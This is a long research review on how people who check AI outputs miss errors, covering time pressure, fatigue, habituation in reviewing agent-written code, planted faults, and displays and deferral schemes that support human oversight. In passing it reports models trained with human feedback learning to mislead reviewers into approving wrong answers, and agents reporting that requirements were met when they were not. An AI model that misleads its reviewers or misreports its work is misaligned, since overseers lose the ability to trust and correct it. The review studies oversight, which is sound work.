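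In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), nearly 400 people evaluated sources, and those with enough time judged the sources' relevance, trustworthiness and stance better than those with too little. But among people with enough time, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44% for those without one. Some may have let the model judge the sources for them and so gained little from the extra time.

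None of these four experiments had people approve or reject finished AI outputs under different time limits. Studies with that task tend to give everyone the same limit. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge a language model's answers, and compared the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards answers people rate highly. Training increased the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% on reading questions and by 18.3% on programming problems. Wen and colleagues call these approvals false positives, but they count as misses here.

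That comparison isolates the effect of training, but the effect of the time limit is still unknown. With an hour per answer, people might have caught most of the extra errors, or they might have found the answers just as convincing.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) set a much shorter limit of 45 seconds for its 75 participants to decide whether the solution to a maths problem was correct. They had to guess if they ran out of time. An earlier pilot allowed a minute, but it had only ten participants and included different kinds of solutions, some of them deliberately deceptive, so comparing the two wouldn't show how the extra 15 seconds affected accuracy.

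The main study's data could still show whether hits and false alarms changed over a session, if the records include the order and time of each judgment. The study collected 15,983 judgments, about 213 per person, which would take up to 2.7 hours at 45 seconds each. The researchers knew the correct answers, gave each person a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, and assigned the solutions at random.

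### Feeling exhausted

People who supervise AI systems report that the work is tiring. Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) describes a survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. The article links certain patterns of AI use to mental fatigue, and distinguishes the acute exhaustion of intensive AI oversight from chronic burnout. It quotes a software founder who wrote that he ends each day exhausted from managing the work, not from the work itself.

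Survey respondents reported their AI use, their experiences at work and how they felt. Their answers are good evidence that some of them feel worn out, but the survey didn't measure how many faults they missed. Jobs at companies that use AI heavily may also be more demanding in other ways, so the survey alone can't show that oversight caused the exhaustion.

Exhaustion can be a sign of careful checking. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an interview study, one participant complained of having to work harder with AI because they were accountable for the result and had to read it line by line. A colleague who approved everything unread would be less tired but would miss more errors. If the people who check most are often the most tired, then in a survey the most exhausted reviewers could also be the most accurate.

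People also don't always notice how hard they are working. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased workload when people were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. It argues that people still had to understand the code, and also had to manage the AI and compare its output with their own understanding. This extra work may not feel demanding because AI assistants are designed to make work seem easier.

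In the coding experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether their solutions met the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks where people failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results didn't significantly lower their confidence in the second round.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the task where they succeeded, and one said the opposite. But someone who has just found a defect has good reason to feel thorough, so the success may partly explain the rating.

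Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch didn't distinguish the defects that reviewers fixed from those they missed. Physiological arousal declined gradually over the session, while the share of defects that reviewers fixed nearly doubled. The researchers think the reviewers were settling into the task. A device that used falling arousal to detect failing attention would have issued warnings while these reviewers were improving.

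## How do reviewers of AI outputs depart from the model?

People who review AI outputs often check less when checking takes more effort or when they trust the AI more, as the rational inattention model predicts. They also do things the model doesn't obviously predict, such as deferring to a score because it supposedly came from an AI. Researchers rarely measure what reviewers believe about the AI or how much effort a check takes them, so it is hard to tell whether behaviour that looks irrational is a sensible response to the effort of checking.

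### When people say they check

Before its coding experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful checking. They mentioned the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said that when rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality". Another would not use AI output directly for high-value work. A third examined the AI's work closely at first, but stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job.

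The interviewees' reasons for checking less match the model. Low stakes mean a small penalty K for a missed fault, a rush raises the attention cost λ, and a run of good outputs lowers the reviewer's estimate of the AI's error rate q. But people can come up with sensible reasons afterwards for something they did out of habit. Twelve interviews also can't show how strongly each reason affects behaviour, so the experiments matter more.

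### The effort of correcting an error

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment with 2,784 US residents who did small paid tasks online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant either accepted the figure or marked it as wrong. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

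Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so the typing seems to have made their criterion for rejecting a figure stricter.

The entropy model predicts this if we count the typing as a loss to the reviewer. As before, we assume that 30% of outputs are faulty, that the reviewer loses 1 for each missed fault or false alarm, and that λ is 0.5. If the reviewer also loses 0.1 for every rejection, rejecting a faulty output leaves them 0.9 better off than accepting it, and rejecting a sound one leaves them 1.1 worse off. The hit rate then falls from 70% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 2.7%. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changes, while c rises from about 0.6 to 0.8.

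Participants who had to type the right figure were no less accurate overall. They got 68% of decisions right, compared with 66% for the others, and a regression with controls showed no difference. The requirement may have helped them somewhat, because they first had to find the figure in the table, and some probably discovered in the process that the AI's figure was correct.

People also caught errors more often when the errors were easy to check. They corrected 82% of figures with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. This pattern fits the idea that people check less when checking takes more effort, but some participants may have checked carefully without understanding the rules.

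### First impressions, a bonus and attitudes to AI

The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. Only the remaining seven figures, four of them wrong, counted towards the results. The two groups made almost the same decisions on those seven.

This looks like a clear failure to learn. Someone who starts by considering all error rates equally likely should estimate the error rate at 20% after three correct figures and at 80% after three wrong ones. With the costs used above, the model then predicts hit rates of 47% and 98%, respectively.

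The real prediction is probably much weaker, though. Participants apparently got no feedback, so an early error could lower their trust only if they noticed it. They may also have arrived with firm views about AI. Someone whose prior belief carries as much weight as 30 earlier outputs with 9 errors would move their expected error rate only from 30% to 27% or 36%. Since more than half of the later figures were wrong, a good first impression could also have worn off after a table or two. Beck and colleagues couldn't look for an effect that faded because the software didn't record the order in which each participant saw the later tables.

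Offering a bonus didn't make participants more accurate either. Half of them learned at the start that the most accurate 10% would receive £0.75 on top of the £1.95 that everyone got for the task. But this incentive was very small. If working harder doubled someone's chance of winning from 10% to 20%, they would earn an extra 7.5 pence on average. The ten tables took about nine minutes, so a participant who spent twice as long on them would earn roughly 50 pence an hour for the extra time. A rational participant would ignore the offer. The result is therefore weak evidence that people fail to respond to incentives, especially reviewers who could lose their jobs over a serious mistake.

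People's attitude to AI and automation, which the researchers had surveyed a week earlier, best predicted their performance. Among the 1,230 participants who took that survey, sceptics rejected more figures and were more accurate, while enthusiasts accepted more wrong ones.

Scepticism helped partly because so many of the figures were wrong. If a sceptic and an enthusiast were equally good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, with a d′ of about 1.1, the sceptic might reject 75% of faulty outputs and 35% of sound ones, and the enthusiast 65% and 25%. On four faulty outputs and three sound ones, the sceptic would be right 71% of the time and the enthusiast 69%. If only 5% of outputs were faulty, the sceptic would be right 65.5% of the time and the enthusiast 74.5%. So the experiment doesn't show that sceptics are better at reviewing a reliable system, although they would still catch more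 of its faults.

The model can treat a reviewer's attitude to AI as a belief about the error rate, so it makes sense for sceptics to check more carefully and reject more outputs. If reviewers depart from the model here, it is because a general liking for AI is a poor guide to how often the particular system they are reviewing is wrong.

### The same score from an AI or a colleague

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which they attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. The exercise had five answers, and a list stated which were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For others, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The teachers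 then gave their own grades.

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average distance from the fair grade under the colleague label. The unadjusted difference is only 0.20 points, or about 14%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

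The label also mattered less than the suggestion itself. The list in front of the teachers implied an 8, so a teacher who simply kept the suggested 5 would have been 3 points from the fair grade. When the harsh suggestion carried a colleague's name, teachers still ended up nearly 1.5 points away.

This result is hard to explain with the model. A label can reasonably change how much someone checks if it is evidence of reliability. But here, checking meant counting the right answers on a list of five, which takes almost no effort, and after that the source of the suggestion should not matter. The teachers also rated the AI as less able than the colleague, which should have made them less willing to follow it.

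There is no sign that teachers also kept the AI's lenient grades, which we would expect if they found overruling an AI uncomfortable for reasons unrelated to evidence. For lenient suggestions, the gap was 0.11 points smaller under the AI label, with an interval from −0.63 to +0.41. An effect as large as the one for harsh grades therefore remains possible, though a combined analysis found a significant difference between harsh and lenient grades.

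Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect for harsh grades to how able the grader seemed, but this is hard to reconcile with the lower ability ratings teachers gave the AI. Teachers also rated the grader after choosing their own grade, so they may have adjusted the ratings to justify their choice. Each teacher graded one exercise, for a €0.50 donation to charity. Teachers who have to face the student might take more care.

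AI labels don't always make people defer to AI. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated questions labelled as ChatGPT's work as slightly less relevant and less well worded than questions labelled as human work. The students were judging quality, not looking for errors, and all the average ratings were high. Still, the results make it unlikely that an AI label has one fixed effect. The effect may depend on whether people think the task suits a machine, as strictly counting right answers might.

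### Recruiters with a better AI

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is a well-known study of people paying less attention because their AI is good. In the experiment, as described in HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some had no AI, and the rest had a version that was right about 75%, 85% or 99% of the time. The recruiters knew beforehand which version they had. Those with the 75% version spent longer on each application and were less likely to follow the AI's recommendation automatically. They also outperformed those with the 85% version.

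The model predicts the loss of attention, but the worse results are harder to explain. In the entropy model with equal penalties for the two kinds of mistake, total mistakes stay at about 12 per 100 at both error rates, so the better AI should neither help nor hurt.

With a small change to the model, a more accurate AI can lead to more mistakes. Suppose a recruiter must either read a résumé properly or not at all. Reading catches 60% of the AI's mistakes, and the recruiter considers the effort of reading one résumé 12% as bad as a wrong decision. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, reading 100 résumés prevents 15 mistakes and takes effort equivalent to 12, so the recruiter reads them and 10 mistakes remain. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, reading would prevent only 9 mistakes for the same effort, so the recruiter skips it and all 15 mistakes remain. The recruiter is better off, since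 mistakes and effort together fall from the equivalent of 22 mistakes to 15. The employer, who cares about the hires and not about the recruiter's effort, is worse off because there are 5 more mistakes.

The result is compatible with rational behaviour but doesn't prove it. The recruiters may have trusted the 85% version of the AI more than it deserved. HBS AI Institute suggests that the recruiters with the weakest AI learned where it went wrong and adjusted, which would have made their later checks more effective. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask recruiters how often they thought the AI was wrong and measure how much an extra minute on a résumé helped.

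### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

Code review provides longer records. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a pull request is a proposed change to a project. A reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. *Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

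The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. It rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth, a drop of 22%, and the number of words in them fell by 28%.

The reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and the reviewers may have learned which jobs to give an agent and how to describe those jobs. If the code improved as a result, it would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments, and inspecting it less closely would be rational.

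Several findings also suggest habituation. Approval rates rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and the calendar date explained little beyond that. If better agents were the cause, everyone's approval rates should have risen at about the same time. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so the work probably didn't become much easier to judge. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. People whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

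This evidence is inconclusive. A person's review count rises with the date, and the typical reviewer in the study did only 17 reviews, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Someone who learns to use agents well would also improve with experience and not with the date. The comparison with human-written code includes everyone who reviewed in a given month and doesn't follow the same people over time. The link between approvals and comments could be partly automatic, since people probably write fewer comments when they approve.

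We can't tell from approval rates which of the two readings is right. Suppose that at first 85.6% of pull requests need more work when a reviewer sees them, and the reviewer withholds approval from 80% of those and from 10% of the ones that are ready. The approval rate is then 30.1%, which matches the observed rate. The next two rows show different ways to reach 36.8%.

| | Need more work | Reviewer's hit rate | Approved | Approved but not ready, per 100 |
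|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews | 85.6% | 80% | 30.1% | 17 |
| Later, if the code improves | 76.0% | 80% | 36.8% | 15 |
| Later, if the reviewer checks less | 85.6% | 72% | 36.8% | 24 |

The approval log is the same in the last two rows, but fewer bad changes get through in one and many more in the other. *Habituation at the Gate* does not measure code quality directly, so to find out which row is right, someone would have to test a random sample of approved changes from each half without knowing which half each change came from.

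That test would still miss changes that nobody formally reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Someone may have looked at them without leaving a comment. But if reviewers stop leaving formal reviews as they grow more trusting, they drop out of the data, and the data understate how much scrutiny falls.

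### What reviewers write

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examined 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers for possible signs of mechanical reviewing, such as comments becoming shorter, more repetitive or less specific. The comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, and four standard measures of variety and usefulness showed no trend. The reviewers seem to have written fewer comments, but of much the same kind.

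Each reviewer's style did drift. Yu and colleagues used a language model to represent each comment as a point in space, and found that a reviewer's early and late comments were further apart than they would be if the comments were shuffled. But different reviewers drifted in different directions, and some may have been reviewing different code. Approval rates also tended to change before the frequency with which comments mentioned specific pieces of code, so an organisation that watched for vaguer comments as an early warning would probably notice them only after approvals had changed.

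The steady quality of the comments slightly weakens the case for habituation but doesn't rule it out. The record would look the same if a reviewer approved half the changes unread and commented on the rest as carefully as ever, or if the reviewer read everything and found fewer faults.

Other studies disagree about whether AI-written code gets less attention. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones but were merged into the project faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code. Reviewers in that study may have been too short of time to comment as much on any code, rather than especially trusting of AI.

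### Twice as much code

Lack of time also explains much of what happened at a software company studied from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked each engineer to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. The table gives approximate figures from before the request and from the end of the study.

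| | Before | End |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share approved by a person without comment | 50% | 50% |
| Share reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. If each reviewer can manage only a fixed number of careful reviews, the share of pull requests with a written comment should fall from 39% to 39 × 1.5/3.1, or about 19%. It fell to 21%. Reviewers may have been as careful as before with the changes they commented on, but there were far more changes to review. This pattern is close to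 You and colleagues' model of peer review, in which reviewers verify what they have time for and judge the rest by appearance.

These reviewers showed little sign of being easier on AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The pull requests that the company had marked as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer between first review and merging. This comparison is only suggestive, because the company may have marked some kinds of change more often than others.

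Developers undid no larger a share of changes than before, despite the thinner review. The lost scrutiny may still have mattered, because developers undo a change only when someone notices a problem with it, and a subtle fault can go unnoticed for months. The automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people would have found. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage.

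### Wrong beliefs, missing costs and weak incentives

Some reviewers depart from the model because they misjudge the AI, and others because they misjudge their own checking. In the coding experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. That difference fits the model if checking takes beginners more effort. But the beginners' confidence wasn't correspondingly lower, as it should have been if they understood how little they had verified. The percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

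Many participants also overestimated what a check could show. The instructions warned them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, but one participant said that when the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". Another asked the agent that had written the code to write the tests too. In 23 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, people did extra checks, but only general ones. Under the model, people get the most useful information they can for their effort, but these participants learned very little from theirs.

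Other departures arise because the standard model leaves out some of the effort of reviewing, most clearly the effort of typing a correction, but also that of starting to read a résumé. The model also values a check only for what it reveals about the output under review, although checking helps reviewers stay able to check. One interviewee complained of coding skills that were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote everything. A reviewer who ignores this benefit will check less than is good for them in the long run.

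We can explain almost any departure from the model by inventing a disincentive that the model omits. Such an explanation is convincing only if it also predicts something we haven't already used to justify it. The effort of typing does this, since it correctly predicts fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. A general reluctance to overrule AI is less convincing, because it should have affected the teachers' lenient grades too.

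Failures to respond to incentives are the hardest departures to establish. The bonus for the emissions task was too small to test anything, but people responded only weakly to much larger differences in reward in the experiments with coloured balls, which suggests that such failures do occur. A more direct hint comes from an interviewee who knowingly accepted AI output without evaluating it, said that this was "not good" and called it a discipline problem. In the model, people check exactly as much as they want to, given the effort. Someone who wants to check more and doesn't has a self-control problem, which neither a lower error rate nor better information about the AI would solve. Another interviewee said that when very busy they might not even realise that they had stopped thinking about the output. This is consistent with the model, which doesn't require people to be aware of their choices,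 but a reviewer who hasn't noticed the lapse is unlikely to correct it when an important case arrives.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by telling some reviewers the AI's true error rate and paying others a substantial sum for each correct decision. If learning the error rate changes how much reviewers check, they had been wrong about it. If only the money does, they had probably judged that checking wasn't worth the effort. If neither has an effect, either the task is too hard for them or they aren't deciding how much to check by weighing the effort against the benefits.

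## Which changes to sessions and workload help reviewers?

A remedy reduces missed faults only if it addresses the reason reviewers miss them. Rest may help a tired reviewer, but not one who approves drafts unread because the AI is rarely wrong, or one who has 36 seconds for a three-minute check. Researchers have tested some remedies on airport screeners and radiologists, and others only in simulations.

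### Breaks and shorter sessions

Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly assigns breaks or session lengths to people who check AI outputs. The closest experiment comes from airport security, where screeners search X-ray images of cabin baggage for weapons and explosives. EU rules limit them to 20 minutes of this at a time, followed by a ten-minute break or another job at the checkpoint. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, says the limit probably comes from laboratory vigilance studies, not from research on screeners.

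In one of Buser's studies, two groups of screeners examined images in a laboratory for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, and the other worked without breaks. Performance did not decline over the hour, and the breaks had no effect on it. The screeners' criterion (how readily they flagged an image) did shift over time, and working without breaks may have been more distressing. The comparison is valid only if the two groups were similar at the start.

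Buser also analysed four months of real work at a European airport, where screeners examined images in a separate room for up to an hour. As the session went on, they rejected fewer bags and worked faster, much like the breast-screening readers, but their hit rate fell only when they had to get through many images per minute. The Zurich research centre CASRA (2018) describes an earlier airport study in which performance fell after ten minutes under a high workload. Buser suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. But screeners differed widely in how long they worked, and if those who tired early also stopped early, the data would understate the decline.

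Breaks can't improve accuracy much if it barely declines during a session. If a break after every 50 women fully reversed the small decline in the Norwegian breast-screening records, the average hit rate over 150 women would rise from about 87.4% to 88.3%, and the false-alarm rate from about 4.7% to 5.1%.

Breaks also take time away from checking. In the earlier example of a reviewer with 60 minutes for 20 drafts, a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work would leave only 40 minutes for checking, and the hit rate would fall from 63% to 49%. To prevent that drop, the breaks would have to make each minute of checking 50% more effective. Breaks make more sense if the review is not urgent or if the reviewer has other useful work to do during them.

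For sessions of up to an hour, the evidence favours limiting the pace over shortening the session. It applies less to very long shifts, such as those of the trainee radiologists who made more errors after ten hours at work.

### Interruptions

Unlike a break, which comes between items, an interruption can stop a reviewer partway through one. In *Impact of Interruptions During Screening Mammography on Physician Well-Being and Patient Care*, Yoon, Ballantyne and colleagues (2024) had nine radiologists read 150 mammograms both with and without interruptions. The radiologists read 75 cases in each of four rounds, with six weeks between the second and third. Of the 150 women, 25 had subtle cancers.

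One sixth of the women had cancer, so we can work out the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F from the published figures. The share of women recalled is H/6 + 5F/6, and the share of correct decisions is H/6 + 5(1 − F)/6.

| | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 31.4% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 73.6% | 69.5% |
| Hit rate, calculated | 65% | 65% |
| False-alarm rate, calculated | 25% | 30% |
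| d′, calculated | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The extra mistakes were nearly all false alarms. The radiologists also felt busier, more tired and less satisfied with their own performance when people interrupted them. But the differences in recalls and correct decisions were only just statistically significant. With 225 readings of cancers in each condition, the study could also have missed a change of several percentage points in the hit rate.

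It seems sensible to hold non-urgent messages until a reviewer has finished a draft, although no trial of AI review has tested this. A physician comparing a draft with a patient's record has to remember what she has already checked, and an interruption could make her lose track. A telephone call improved detection in Mackworth's experiment, but his watchers had only a pointer to look at, so they had little to lose track of.

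### Planted faults

Real threats are rare in passengers' bags, so airports use threat image projection, software that adds pictures of bombs, guns or knives to about 1–4% of the bags' X-ray images. It records whether the screener notices each one, and screeners get feedback on their decisions. A similar system for AI drafts would insert known errors into some of them and stop those drafts from going out, even if the reviewer approved them.

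Experiments confirm that people change their criterion for reporting a target when targets become more or less common. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the summary of an experiment in which people searched simulated baggage. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When 98% of bags contained a target, people instead raised more false alarms. They didn't answer "yes" any faster, so haste doesn't explain the change. Buser also varied the share of targets and found the usual prevalence effect. Planting more faults should therefore make reviewers catch a larger share of faults, but also reject more sound drafts.

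At the rates that airports use, that effect may be modest. A threat in one bag out of 50 is still rare, and in the laboratory experiment with moving dots, detection fell steeply even when 6% of the relevant dots were targets. Planted faults probably help at least as much by giving people feedback and a reason to check. In the earlier example of a bonus for fault-free work, the bonus had to be $125 to make checking worthwhile when 1% of drafts were faulty. If the organisation plants three faults for every real one and counts them towards the bonus, 4% of drafts are faulty and the required bonus falls to about $31.

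Planting errors works only if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. Buser cites a finding that a third of projected threats look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. A reviewer who learned to spot clumsy planted errors could score well and still miss the AI's own mistakes. The planted errors should therefore imitate errors the system has made.

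Planted faults also let an organisation measure how many errors reviewers miss. Using data from a large European airport, Buser found that screeners' detection of projected threats can be a valid measure of how well they detect real ones. However, each screener must see about 100 projected threats for the measure to reach a reliability of 0.7, where 1 is perfectly consistent. A physician who reviews 50 drafts a day, 2% of them with planted faults, would need 100 working days to see that many, which is too slow to show whether she is tiring on a given afternoon. Pooling results across physicians is quicker. In 20 working days, 29 physicians would judge 580 planted faults, roughly enough to detect a fall in the group's hit rate from 80% in the first half of a session to 70% in the second.

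When performance is measured with d′, reviewers can seem to have become worse at spotting faults when they have only become readier to reject. Suppose planted faults have this effect on a reviewer, raising the false alarm rate from 2% to 10%. With the pattern Buser describes for X-ray images, the hit rate might rise from 65% to 80%, while d′ would fall from 2.4 to 2.1. For baggage screening, Buser found d′ less suitable than d_a, a related measure that allows suspicion to vary more among faulty items than among sound ones.

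### Displays that make checking easier

A better display might help when people skip checks because checking takes too much effort. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants checked the work of an AI agent that looks up information and carries out tasks on websites. The agent's standard display lists every step with screenshots and summaries.

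In the first study, people supervised the agent on several tasks. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive.

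The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a second display explained the answer in a paragraph with links to evidence, and a third listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the list. People took nearly nine minutes per task with the list and about six and a half with the others. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap in accuracy. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

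The third study was a controlled comparison of the standard display and a new one that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's steps. Each person judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong, under a soft limit of five minutes.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 73% | 77% |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
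| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the whole gain came from two fewer false alarms. The main apparent benefit is that people found errors faster, but the 95% interval for that effect includes zero. The evidence that people became more confident in their mistakes is slightly stronger, because the interval for that effect just excludes zero.

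Under the rational inattention model, people should catch more errors when information takes less effort to get. Here they seem to have saved time instead. One reason may be that they could redo the task themselves in a browser, whichever display they had. Another may be that a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the report was wrong. Such ticks may make reviewers expect fewer errors without making the AI more reliable. Software might also do worse at writing the highlights and lists, which the researchers wrote by hand.

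Letting reviewers reject an output without correcting it should remove one reason for accepting errors. Beck and colleagues found that participants rejected fewer AI-extracted figures when they had to type in a correction.

### Fewer and better-chosen items

Rest and a better display don't give an overloaded reviewer enough time, but reviewing fewer drafts can help if they are well chosen. Suppose the clinic from the earlier section has an hour to check 100 drafts, 10 of them faulty, and the chance of finding a fault depends on the minutes spent, as in the 20-draft example. A reviewer who spends 36 seconds on every draft catches 1.8 faults on average. A reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each of 40 randomly chosen drafts catches only 1.6. But if software can pick 40 drafts that contain 8 of the 10 faults, the reviewer catches 3.1.

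*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this approach on people who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted the estimates to match how often such statements really were true. They calculated from a first experiment with 1,501 participants that the AI should decide alone when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide the rest. A second experiment compared this arrangement with others. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

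| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Sending people only the statements the AI was uncertain about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and more than halved their work. This helped because people did worse than the AI on statements it was confident about. They relied too much on their own judgement there, and they spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was confident were true than on uncertain ones. People did better than the AI on the uncertain statements.

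Still, this is the strongest experimental evidence for any remedy in this section, and the principle should carry over to other reviewing. The thresholds should not, because they treat all mistakes as equally harmful, and nearly a third of the statements that the AI accepts alone near the upper threshold are false. In a clinic, a draft with a 5% chance of a dangerous error should go to a physician before one with a 30% chance of a spelling mistake. The AI can also be wrong when its estimated confidence is high, so people should check a random sample of what it handles alone. Otherwise nobody would notice if its estimates stopped being accurate.

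People also add less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

### Handing cases to the AI as people tire

A system that chooses cases for people could also take account of how tired they are. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present a method of this kind called FALCON. For each image in a series, it decides whether an AI or a person should classify it. The person's accuracy depends on ρ, the number of images the person has already handled. After a short warm-up, it follows the curve

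w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − m)))

In this model, the person's accuracy depends on ρ, the number of images they have handled in the session. Accuracy starts near its peak, w_peak, and falls towards a floor, w_base. It is halfway down when ρ reaches m, and k sets how steep the fall is. Images that go to the AI leave ρ unchanged, and ρ doesn't fall until the next session, so accuracy never recovers during a session, however long the AI takes over.

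FALCON learns its assignment rule from simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images. It gets a reward for each correct classification and must keep the person's share of the work within set limits. In tests on four sets of images, it was more accurate than earlier methods, which don't account for fatigue. On an overall score out of 100, it beat the best of them by 0.9 to 3 points. But the tests used simulated people, whose accuracy followed the same type of curve as in training.

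The best way to divide work between a person and an AI depends heavily on the person's accuracy curve. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the curve has a peak of 95%, a floor of 50% and a steepness of 0.09. Over a session of 200 images, accuracy falls to about 94% after 50 images, 73% after 100 and 51% after 150. If the AI is right 65% of the time and all images are equally hard, the best split gives the person about 108 images and the AI the other 92. But if the person's accuracy actually stays at 90% throughout, giving the AI those 92 images causes about 23 extra mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also found that when simulated people stayed accurate, dividing the work had no clear advantage over leaving it all to the person or the AI alone.

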